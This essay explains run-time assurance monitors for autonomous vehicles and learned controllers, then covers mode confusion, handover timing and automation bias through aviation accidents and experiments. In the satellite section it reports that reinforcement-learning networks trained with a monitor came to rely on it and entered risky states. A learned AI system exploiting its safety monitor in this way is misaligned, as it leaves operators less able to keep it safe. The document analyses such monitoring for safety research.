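An operator can check the forecast before take-off, but the vehicle has to respect limits on position, speed and height throughout the flight. The controller itself may be too complex to rely on for this. A neural network, for example, gets its behaviour from training instead of from rules that an engineer wrote, so nobody can read through it and confirm that it will never cross a boundary. *Run-time assurance* adds a simpler function between the controller and the vehicle. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*,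 describe a common design:

1. The main controller proposes a command. It can be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether a backup controller could still keep the vehicle within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup's command replaces it.
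5. The main controller regains control once the danger has passed or, in some designs, only after a further condition is met, such as a reset by a person.

The F-16's ground-collision system works this way with a human as the main controller. Its backup is the roll upright and 5 g pull-up.

It isn't enough for the monitor to check that the next state breaks no limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore distinguish two sets of states, where a state includes the vehicle's position, its speed and anything else that affects its motion:

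- The *allowed set* contains every state that breaks no limit. The car is still in this set.
- The *safe set* contains only the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle in the allowed set from then on. The car has already left it.

Let x be the current state, u the proposed command, F(x, u) the state that the command would lead to by the next check, and S the safe set. The monitor applies this rule:

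if F(x, u) is in S, carry out u; otherwise, carry out the backup's command

A vehicle that starts in S stays in S, because every command that the monitor accepts leads to another state in S, and so does every backup command, by the definition of S. This holds regardless of how the controller chose u, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without verifying the monitor again. F must be accurate, the measurements must be correct and the backup must work.

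A computer cannot simulate a flight forever, so designers choose a condition in which the vehicle can safely remain, and the monitor checks that the backup can reach it without breaking a limit on the way. A drone can land, a spacecraft can enter an orbit clear of other craft, and an aeroplane can fly in circles, though only while its fuel lasts.

### A capsule approaching a docking port

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the safe set with a spacecraft moving in a straight line towards an obstacle. Here is a version with invented numbers. A capsule's thrusters can change its speed by at most 0.02 metres per second each second, and the backup brakes at full power. At a closing speed of v, the capsule needs v²/(2 × 0.02) metres to stop. If the port is d metres away, the capsule is in the safe set when:

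v² ≤ 2 × 0.02 × d

The capsule is now 26.5 metres from the port and closing at 1 metre per second. The monitor checks once a second, and the controller could propose any of these commands:

| Command for the next second | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up at full power | 25.49 m | 1.02 m/s | 26.01 m | Rejected |
| Coast | 25.50 m | 1.00 m/s | 25.00 m | Accepted |
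| Brake at full power | 25.51 m | 0.98 m/s | 24.01 m | Accepted |

If the controller's command would speed up the capsule, the backup brakes instead. The monitor allows one second of coasting, but another second would leave 24.5 metres when the capsule needs 25, so the backup would take over. For a real docking, designers would also permit a small speed at contact, because the two craft have to touch.

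Full braking is a crude response to a command that was only slightly too fast, and repeated switching between controller and backup can wear out equipment. Another kind of monitor finds the safe command closest to the proposed one. In this case, it would let the capsule speed up at just under half power. This method is smoother but takes more computing.

ASTM F3269 was the first ASTM standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, according to Hobbs and colleagues. It covers designs in which a monitor switches from a complex controller to one or more backups, and its second edition allows other kinds of filter. Supporters of the switching design want engineers to focus their checks on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are simple enough to verify. Following such a standard does not ensure that a designer chooses the right limits.

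### False triggers, shared sensors and missing hazards

Unnecessary braking uses a little extra time and fuel in the capsule, but a false trigger in a fighter can make pilots distrust the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the F-16 system off. The designers based its timing on a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They chose to start a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. For low flying, pilots can select smaller safety margins, which give less protection.

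Smaller margins leave less room for errors in the monitor's model. Suppose the capsule's thrusters have worn and can slow it by only 0.015 metres per second each second, so it needs 33 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. If the monitor is still set to 0.02 and starts braking at 25.5 metres, the capsule will hit the port at almost 0.5 metres per second. The designers could use 0.015 from the start, but then every capsule with unworn thrusters would have to brake about eight metres earlier than necessary. *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020) notes that a backup's safe region can be too restrictive for the vehicle to perform its task.

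A monitor that uses the same sensors as the controller is subject to the same errors. If the only range sensor overstates the distance by five metres, the capsule will be 20.5 metres from the port when the monitor starts braking at an indicated 25.5. Even with full braking from there, it will arrive at about 0.4 metres per second. A second, independent sensor could reveal the error, although the Qantas upset shows that comparing sensors doesn't always work.

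False data can also make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation unit could make the F-16 system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Separate checks therefore test for missing or implausible data and block the automatic recovery if a supporting system has failed. An alert pilot can then avoid the ground without the automatic recovery, but a vehicle with nobody in control would need another fallback.

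An aircraft can't always stay within all its limits at once. If it is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area, one experimental design deals with the more urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the boundary. An integrated design searches for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues say it takes much more time and money to develop.

None of these designs protects against a hazard that nobody included. The estuary drone stays at least 60 metres above the water and away from other aircraft, but it could hit a 70-metre crane on a passing barge without breaking any limit in the table.

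### A learned controller for satellites

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a three-year US Air Force Research Laboratory project that combined a learned controller, a monitor and an operator's interface for satellites. In the main test problem, one or more satellites inspect another. Neural networks learned to do this in simulation by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The monitor checks each command and changes it if necessary, while a person supervises on the loop.

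The monitor prevents collisions, makes a satellite slow down as it gets closer to its target, and keeps sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun. It also enforces limits that protect the battery and the fuel supply. Another limit covers thruster failure by requiring that the satellite's natural motion not carry it into the other craft if it loses power. The paper gives the total as 14 limits but lists only 11.

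Operators can change a limit's value, rank the limits or switch some off. They can also choose between networks with different priorities, such as saving fuel or time, and send scripted commands that override the network. The team had hoped to let operators adjust a network's priorities during a mission, but the method wasn't mature enough. Operators therefore have more influence over the limits than over the learned controller. This influence gives them real control, but they could also switch off the wrong limit, so a designer who copies this arrangement should decide which limits one operator may change alone.

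In one experiment, networks that trained with the monitor came to depend on it unless their training also penalised them for needing it. The dependent networks entered risky states and relied on the monitor to take over. If an operator switched off a limit, such a network could be more dangerous than one that had learned to stay safe without relying on the monitor.

Hobbs and colleagues tested the networks and monitor in simulation and on drones that imitated the motion of satellites, but not in orbit. Most versions of the monitor needed less than two milliseconds per decision on the processors tested, fast enough to check commands ten times a second. The team deferred studying whether the interface helps operators understand the system, so the evidence for the monitor is much stronger than the evidence for the human's role.

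### Learned controllers in a fighter

Learned controllers have already flown a real fighter, the X-62A VISTA, with pilots aboard who could stop them. The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses this modified two-seat F-16 for experiments. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme that first put the controllers in it. In earlier simulations, they had won five out of five dogfights against human pilots. But according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024), they had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

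The controllers first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems, but the controllers behaved somewhat differently than they had in simulation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, they flew 21 missions before the dogfights began, with two pilots aboard who switched between controllers. In September 2023, the X-62A started two weeks of mock combat against a crewed F-16.

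The safety pilots could disengage the learned controller at any time, and Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to during the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) reports DARPA's claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. These are good results for such violent manoeuvres, but they come from the organisations that ran the tests. Twenty-one missions and two weeks of dogfights are also far too little flying to measure rare failures. Even if the pilots never had to disengage the controller, we can't tell from this how often the aircraft's own safety software had to correct it.

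The X-62A flew with learned controllers again in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights with 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet. This time the controller used live data from an infrared sensor instead of simulated target data, so the test included sensor errors. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, in parallel tests, the school tested improved safety rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. People were still aboard for at least one of the intercept missions; a photo caption in Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* names two of them.

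### Whether advance limits are enough

When the purpose of human control is safety, limits set before flight can provide much of what is needed. People decide what the vehicle must never do, and a monitor can enforce that faster than a pilot could. But limits don't determine what the vehicle does within them. The estuary drone could circle until its battery runs low and land back where it started, without breaking any limit or delivering the blood samples to the hospital.

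Blanks and colleagues think it logical for the operator to remain accountable for decisions that automation makes. To be accountable, the operator needs to be able to configure the system and understand how its settings affect its behaviour.

Limits set before flight are weakest when the right action is to break one. US rules let the pilot in command depart from the rules in an emergency that requires immediate action. Blanks and colleagues point out that the operator, as an organisation, has no such authority. They ask but do not answer whether a pilot could use this authority before the flight by configuring the emergency response.

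Like the aircraft approaching the fair, the drone could meet an unexpected crowd. Its battery might be failing when the only listed landing site within reach is a crowded beach. It would then land on an empty mudflat nearby only if someone had ranked avoiding people above landing at a listed site and had given it a sensor that can detect whether a beach is crowded.

Designers could add that rule and that sensor, but they can't do the same for events nobody has thought of. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, observe that autonomous systems have to behave appropriately in circumstances that are often hard to define. A working radio link would let someone on the ground tell the drone about the crowd, but in deep space the signal delay is too long for quick decisions. Without a link, the operator can still make surprises less likely, for example by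 choosing to fly over a fenced field instead of the beach.

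## Showing the crew what the machine is doing and handing back control in time

A person who can intervene can deal with events that no preset limit covers, such as a crowd on the beach where a drone is about to land. They need to know what the machine is doing and have enough time to change what it is doing. Because they lacked one or the other, pilots have crashed aircraft that could still fly.

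### Mode confusion

The same button or lever can have different effects in different modes. In 1995 Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, argued that this flexibility demands more of pilots. Pilots have to know more about how the system works, choose the right mode for the situation, and keep track of which mode is active and what it is doing. They also have to notice mode changes they didn't ask for, because the automation can switch modes by itself when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or a safety limit.

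A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the active mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the textbook *Behind Human Error*, describes it as a joint breakdown of human and machine. The person has lost track of the mode, and the designers have made the machine respond differently to the same input depending on the mode.

Experienced pilots can have this problem too. In an earlier study, Sarter and Woods had twenty of them fly a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with tasks chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge of the flight management system. The pilots could operate it in standard situations, but the study revealed weaknesses that could affect them in unusual situations with little time to think.

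### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people aboard. The captain at the controls was still training on the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the main events:

1. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal descent path. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called *flight level change*. The target altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation began a climb.
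2. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control speed.
3. He lowered the nose. At 500 feet the aircraft was passing through its correct approach speed of 137 knots, with the engines still at idle.
4. The crew started a go-around below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

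The target altitude was 3,000 feet because the pilot had set it less than a minute earlier, in case he had to abandon the approach. He had apparently forgotten this, according to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015).

All three pilots in the cockpit told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to engage and maintain the approach speed. Roger Cox, who investigated the crash for the NTSB, explains why in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. The 777 has a feature that pilots call "wakeup", which turns on the autothrottle if the speed stays below a minimum for one second. It doesn't work when the autothrottle is in HOLD mode, and many other 777 pilots didn't know this either. Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, and Asiana's training slides left it out. One instructor had encountered the exception in flight and warned his students, including the pilot of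 flight 214, but nobody added the warning to the company's manuals.

The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot. Rosenkrans reports that the announcement of the change lasted ten seconds and that nobody saw it. The instructor was busy with the flaps when the pilot selected flight level change. The display showed only the name of the mode, so even a pilot who read it would have needed to know already that HOLD disabled the minimum-speed protection.

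The crew also nearly restored speed control by accident. With the autopilot off, switching off both pilots' flight directors would have reset the autothrottle to a mode that controls speed. According to an NTSB presentation, the two flight directors were never off at the same time, and Boeing's manuals didn't mention this effect.

Asiana argued that the pilots had reasonably relied on the autothrottle. The airline had an interest in blaming the design, but US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem, according to KQED. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to how the crew managed the descent and monitored the speed. It listed the automation's complexity, and Boeing's and Asiana's poor descriptions of it, as contributing factors.

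### Better displays

The simplest remedy is a more noticeable alert. When the automatic thrust disengages on an Airbus, the crew get a warning light, a chime, an amber message and a change on the mode display, according to a report on another incident by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. A chime might have alerted the 777's instructor while he was looking at the flaps. But HOLD is often harmless, and crews learn to ignore a chime that sounds on routine flights, so it would be better to sound one only when HOLD is active and the speed is falling below its target.

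Barshi (2024), a NASA psychologist and pilot, argues in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that systems should indicate not only the current mode but also which change is coming next and when the conditions for an expected change are missing. On flight 214, such a display could have read "no minimum-speed protection". In *The integrated mode management interface*, Hutchins proposed a graphical interface to help pilots understand the autopilot's modes and anticipate its automatic changes. Both proposals address the right gap, which is in pilots' understanding of the automation. The crash is evidence that this gap exists, but it doesn't show that a particular display would close it.

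Crews also need to see how close they are to a limit. Flight 214 lost about one knot per second after it dropped below 137 knots. A display that converts this loss into "seconds until minimum speed" spares the pilot the calculation. The 777 had a low-speed alert, but Asiana told the NTSB that it came too late to recover so near the ground and asked for an earlier, audible alert (AIN, 2014).

The same idea would help a crew supervised by a run-time monitor. The docking capsule in the earlier example was 26.5 metres from the port and needed 25 metres to stop. Its display could show that, at the current speed, the backup would have to start braking within a second and a half. The crew would then recognise the braking when it started and be less likely to mistake it for a fault.

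### Controls that move and push back

Pilots can also learn what the automation is doing from the controls. On a 777, motors move the thrust levers as the autothrottle changes the power, and the control columns move with the autopilot, so a pilot with a hand on the controls can feel both. On Airbus fly-by-wire airliners, the thrust levers stay still while the automatic thrust changes the power, and neither sidestick moves with the autopilot or with the other pilot's stick. Newer designs can combine the two approaches. Gulfstream's G500 business jet, for example, has motors that make its two sidesticks move together.

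Thrust levers that move with the autothrottle did not prevent the crash of flight 214. HOLD mode disconnects the motors that move the levers, so they stayed at idle for 70 seconds, and none of the pilots could later remember where the levers had been. Movement draws attention to a change, but a stationary lever looks the same whether the autothrottle is keeping the power steady or has stopped controlling it.

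Control force can also alert a pilot to falling speed, because on many aircraft the pilot has to pull harder to hold the nose up as the aircraft slows. The pilot of flight 214 hadn't adjusted the trim after disconnecting the autopilot, so he was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds at the normal approach speed. One of the investigators told Rosenkrans that this made the rise to 22 or 23 pounds harder to notice than a rise from zero would have been. The pilot had come from the Airbus A320, on which he didn't trim by hand.

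In *haptic shared control*, the person and the machine steer at the same time, each applying force to the same wheel or stick. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared this with *traded control*, in which the automation lets go as soon as the driver pushes against it. The study put 24 drivers in a simulated car that repeatedly headed for a motorcyclist without warning. The more the driver and the automation fought over the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers liked gentle guidance that matched their own intentions and disliked resistance.

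These results are more about how drivers experience control than about preventing crashes. George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The drivers were 23 to 36 years old, came from one university and knew that the automation might miss something. In aircraft, too, a stick that resists a pilot's mistakes can also resist correct inputs.

### The time test

Good information has to arrive early enough to be useful. A planned takeover can work only if:

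detection + understanding + decision + action + vehicle response < time to harm

Detection and the time to harm both start when the problem begins. Detection ends when the person notices that something is wrong, and each later stage starts when the one before it ends. Understanding ends when the person knows enough to choose a remedy. Vehicle response is the delay between the person's action and its effect, such as the several seconds a jet engine takes to build up power from idle.

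On flight 214, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed. Roughly 11 more passed before he advanced the thrust levers, partly because each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting a go-around. Detection therefore accounted for most of the delay. An alert could have shortened that time, but making it louder would not have resolved the confusion over who should act.

Designers also need to account for crews that are slower than average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten crews take 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 14 and 30 seconds to recover from a failure, and the aircraft would hit the ground after 10 seconds. Two of the ten crews crash, so the chance of a successful correction, *r* in the earlier formula, is only 0.8, even though the average recovery time is 9.4 seconds.

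### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It reached a peak altitude of about 3,060 feet, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. The crew landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and everyone survived.

Investigators wanted to know whether the aircraft could have glided back to a runway. NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes how pilots tried it in a simulator, starting just before the loss of thrust:

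| Destination | Start of the turn | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | Immediately | 5 of 7 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | Immediately | 2 of 6 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | Immediately | 1 of 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | After 35 seconds | None, in one attempt |

The 35 seconds represented the time a real crew would need to recognise how much thrust they had lost and decide what to do. One attempt is weak evidence by itself, but separate glide calculations agree with it. According to these calculations, the aircraft could have reached LaGuardia's runways only if the turn began within about 16 seconds of the bird strike. A crew who needed 35 seconds would therefore have failed the time test for a return to LaGuardia by about 19 seconds.

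The crew of Flight 1549 could still land in the river after the chance to return to LaGuardia had passed. Each option in an emergency can have its own deadline, and the one that looks best may expire first. The captain called a return to LaGuardia an "irrevocable choice", because if the aircraft fell short, he would have nowhere else to land. The simulator results support him, since test pilots who knew what was coming and turned at once still missed the runway in almost half of the attempts. Airbus also told the investigators that a return was technically feasible but that the river seemed the most appropriate choice, according to MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010).

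A computer might have helped the crew decide faster. Flight-planning software can calculate a glide path to a runway in under a second, so a display could show which runways are within reach and for how long. The crew would still have had to judge whether the engines would recover. A small error in the calculated glide could also have led them to come down among buildings, so the display would need to show its margin of error and the next-best option.

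The crew's checklist also took too long for the time available. Airbus had designed it for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet. It required pilots to wait 30 seconds for an engine to restart, then switch the engines off and wait another 30 before trying again. These waits alone would have used more than a quarter of the time between the bird strike and the landing on the river. The crew never reached the parts that covered landing on water.

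### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. As the Flight Safety Foundation explains, the flight control computers rejected the inconsistent data, disconnected the autopilot and switched to *alternate law*, a backup mode with fewer protections. In this mode, the software no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

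The BEA reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The copilot in the right seat took the controls and pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded briefly, twice. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot said that they had lost the speeds, and mentioned alternate law. He then read out the computer's messages in a disorganised way. |
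| 2:10:36 | The left speed display became correct again after 29 seconds. The aircraft was near 37,000 feet and still climbing, although the other copilot had asked the pilot several times to descend. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot selected full power and pulled the nose up. About 15 seconds later, all three speed displays agreed. |
| 2:11:37 | The other copilot took over the controls. The first took them back almost immediately, without saying so. |
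| 2:11:42 | The captain returned. Within seconds, the stall warning stopped after 54 seconds of sounding. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 2:12:02 | Both copilots said that they had no valid displays. About 15 seconds later, the pilot pushed the nose down, and the stall warning started again. |
| 2:13:47 | Both copilots moved their sticks at the same time. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ended. All 228 people aboard died. |

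The crew had more than four minutes, nearly a minute longer than the crew of flight 1549, and detected the original fault within 11 seconds. But they never completed the second stage, understanding. They never agreed that the aircraft had stalled, so the pilot kept raising the nose when he needed to lower it.

The stall warning made this harder. It stopped in a very deep stall, with the wing meeting the air at more than 40 degrees, because the measured speeds were too low to count as valid. Silence could therefore mean either that the aircraft wasn't stalled or that the computers lacked valid speeds. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning came back, so to a confused pilot the correct action could easily have seemed to cause the stall. The BEA later recommended a review of how the warning works at very low speeds, according to Flying.

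The flight director, which shows pilots where to point the nose, may have wrongly indicated a climb, and the pilot may have followed it. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) notes that the recorder didn't store these indications, so investigators had to reconstruct them. The sidesticks weren't linked, so the other copilot couldn't feel the pilot pulling back, though he could see that the aircraft was climbing and had said so.

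### How surprise affects trained pilots

The BEA, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributed the pilot's excessive first inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". Investigators can't confirm a dead pilot's state of mind, but experiments can test whether surprise makes trained pilots perform worse.

Casner and colleagues (2013) tested how 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator responded to emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure, presented either as the pilots had practised them or unexpectedly. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when they knew what was coming, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots when they didn't.

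Landman and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots practise recovering from a stall, then gave each of them one stall they expected and one they didn't. In the surprise stall, the pilots had more trouble following the recovery procedure they had just practised. The sample was small. Volunteers in a simulator also know that something may go wrong and that nobody will die, so real surprises could have a larger effect than the experiment found.

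For designers, the variation in pilots' responses matters as much as the average. Trials in which pilots expect the failure leave out the slow and confused responses, so they make a handover look safer than it is. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an erroneous MCAS activation within three seconds had a similar weakness.

### Handing over suddenly, gradually or from a steady state

On flight 447, the autopilot disconnected when the crew least understood the situation. An abrupt handover does make it clear that a person now has to fly. It suits cases where the aircraft stays stable without help and the pilot is already following the flight closely.

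A gradual handover gives the pilot time to prepare. For example, as ice slowly builds up on the wings, the autopilot may need more and more force to keep the aircraft level. It could warn the crew while it still has plenty of force in reserve, prompt a pilot to hold the controls, and disconnect only when the pilot confirms. This works when the system can detect trouble in advance. On flight 447, the airspeed readings failed within seconds, which left almost no time for a gradual handover.

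Temporarily sharing control can also make it unclear who is flying. The traded control in the driving experiment by George and colleagues addressed this by giving drivers full authority as soon as they pushed the wheel firmly enough. The automation resumed control only after the driver had let go for more than a second, and then gradually. An aircraft could use the same principle.

The other option is for the machine to keep the vehicle steady while the person works out what is wrong. On flight 447, the software could have held the nose angle and engine power from before the fault, since neither measurement came from the blocked probes. All three speed displays agreed again about a minute later, and holding steady might well have kept the aircraft safe until then. However, no software can safely fly for long without reliable speed readings, particularly in turbulence.

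Airbus aircraft already do something similar when their sensors work. An A320 fell below its target speed during a visual approach to Paphos, Cyprus, much as flight 214 did. AAIB (2016), the UK's accident investigators, report that this activated alpha floor, a protection that automatically adds power when the aircraft gets too slow. The protection gave the crew time, and they recovered without injury to any of the 163 people aboard. But the crew still had to fly the go-around well, and during it the aircraft came into potential conflict with another one and its collision-avoidance system issued an instruction.

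The software also helped flight 1549. As the captain pulled back on the stick in the last seconds above the river, it limited the angle of attack and kept the aircraft from stalling. It also weakened his attempts to raise the nose, which slightly reduced his control over the touchdown. He had chosen the river and flown the approach, and the software enforced the angle-of-attack limit when he had little attention to spare for it.

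In terms of the time test, better displays shorten the time the crew need to detect and understand a fault, and a steady fallback lengthens the time before harm. A designer can use both, but the fallback has to run on data that the original fault leaves intact. Otherwise it will be lost when the crew need it, as the stall protection was on flight 447.

### When not to plan a handover

Sometimes no display or fallback can give the crew enough time to take over. If a computer fails three seconds before touchdown during an automatic landing in thick fog, the aircraft can't pause, and a pilot who can't see the runway has no time to work out which readings are still correct. The right design is a fail-operational system, in which a second computer completes the landing.

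A designer should plan no handover for a function if any of these is true:

- Surprised crews in realistic trials, including the slow ones, can't recover before harm occurs.
- The person taking over would have no better information than the machine and no better way to control the vehicle.
- Nobody aboard or on the ground can be relied on to respond, as when a passenger has activated an emergency landing system.

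The machine then has to handle the problem itself, which can have drawbacks, such as the longer missions in the surveillance experiment by Agbeyibor and colleagues. Engineers also have to show that the machine can handle every failure they had left to the crew, which may require extra sensors, a second computer or tighter operating limits.

The pilot can keep the override even when no handover is planned, since a pilot in the fog might still see a truck at the last moment. But the safety assessment should assume the pilot has no chance of correcting the computer failure. If the landing is acceptably safe only when the pilot rescues it in those three seconds, the aircraft shouldn't be landing in that fog.

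## Keeping the human able to monitor and to fly

A crew can have plenty of time to take over and still fail if they have lost the skills they need. On most airline flights, pilots watch the automation do much of the work, so they get little practice at flying by hand and even less at working out why a machine has failed.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can create this problem by working well. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who see people as unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, but gets little chance to use the skills this requires.

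An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments. After a long time watching a machine do this, the same person may overshoot, correct repeatedly, and be unable to tell a plant fault from their own mistake. Their knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for that.

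Bainbridge thought it even less realistic to expect good monitoring. She cited research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. If a computer decides faster than a person and from more information, a person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

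An operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on a normal day. Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well 40 people monitored automation during a simple desktop flight simulation. Participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel while software detected and corrected faults. They had to catch any faults the software missed. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe a version with 24 adults. The software's reliability stayed constant for one group, at either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults corrected, and alternated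 between those two levels every ten minutes for the other.

During the first ten minutes, the groups caught similar shares of the faults that the software missed. After that, the group with alternating reliability did better in every ten-minute block. Its detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate remained low. Whether the software caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference within the constant group. When the software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

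This does not justify building an erratic autopilot. The alternating software caught about 72% of faults on average. If a person catches 80% of the rest, about 56 in every 1,000 faults still go uncorrected. Software that consistently caught 99% would miss 10 in 1,000, even with nobody watching.

The experiments show that people with other work to do can stop checking a machine that behaves consistently, which is called *complacency*. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught faults very efficiently, whether or not the machine's reliability varied. This qualifies Bainbridge's argument, because competing tasks mattered as well as boredom. But the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, and the software failed far more often than a real autopilot does.

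Working pilots also make monitoring mistakes. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and height much more than at the display of the automation's modes. They often failed to check a mode they had selected or to notice when the automation changed modes. Sometimes they looked at the mode display but didn't work out what it meant for the flight, so eye tracking alone can't show that pilots understand the automation.

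Pilots' thoughts can also wander. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 working 747-400 pilots roughly every two minutes during simulated flights what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time. This fell to 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director showing them where to steer, and to 7% when they flew without either aid.

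### Following a machine that is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people supervising a machine to make two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map while steering a simulated aircraft. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

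| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses, out of the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On average, students followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it was actually 94%. Telling people that a machine makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them check it.

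The aid still improved the students' overall score. It led to about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about 6 fewer when it failed. But if an error made during a failure did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the students would have been better off without the aid. In an aircraft, errors during these rare failures could easily be that much worse.

Airline pilots make these errors too. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported an experiment with pilots of aircraft that have computerised displays. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the alerting system then announced a fire that didn't exist, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

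When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" seeing signs they had expected but that had not been there. An airline therefore can't rely only on crews' own accounts to find out whether they check warnings.

Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable did not significantly improve their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so it can't show that feeling accountable caused the better checking. It may be instead that careful pilots feel more accountable. The experiment gives designers little reason to think that assigning responsibility on paper will improve monitoring.

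### Better routine work, worse recovery

Poor monitoring can also slow recovery from a failure. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions in a laboratory with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. When the program failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide for themselves and understood the situation less well. Those who had still taken part in the decisions lost less of their understanding.

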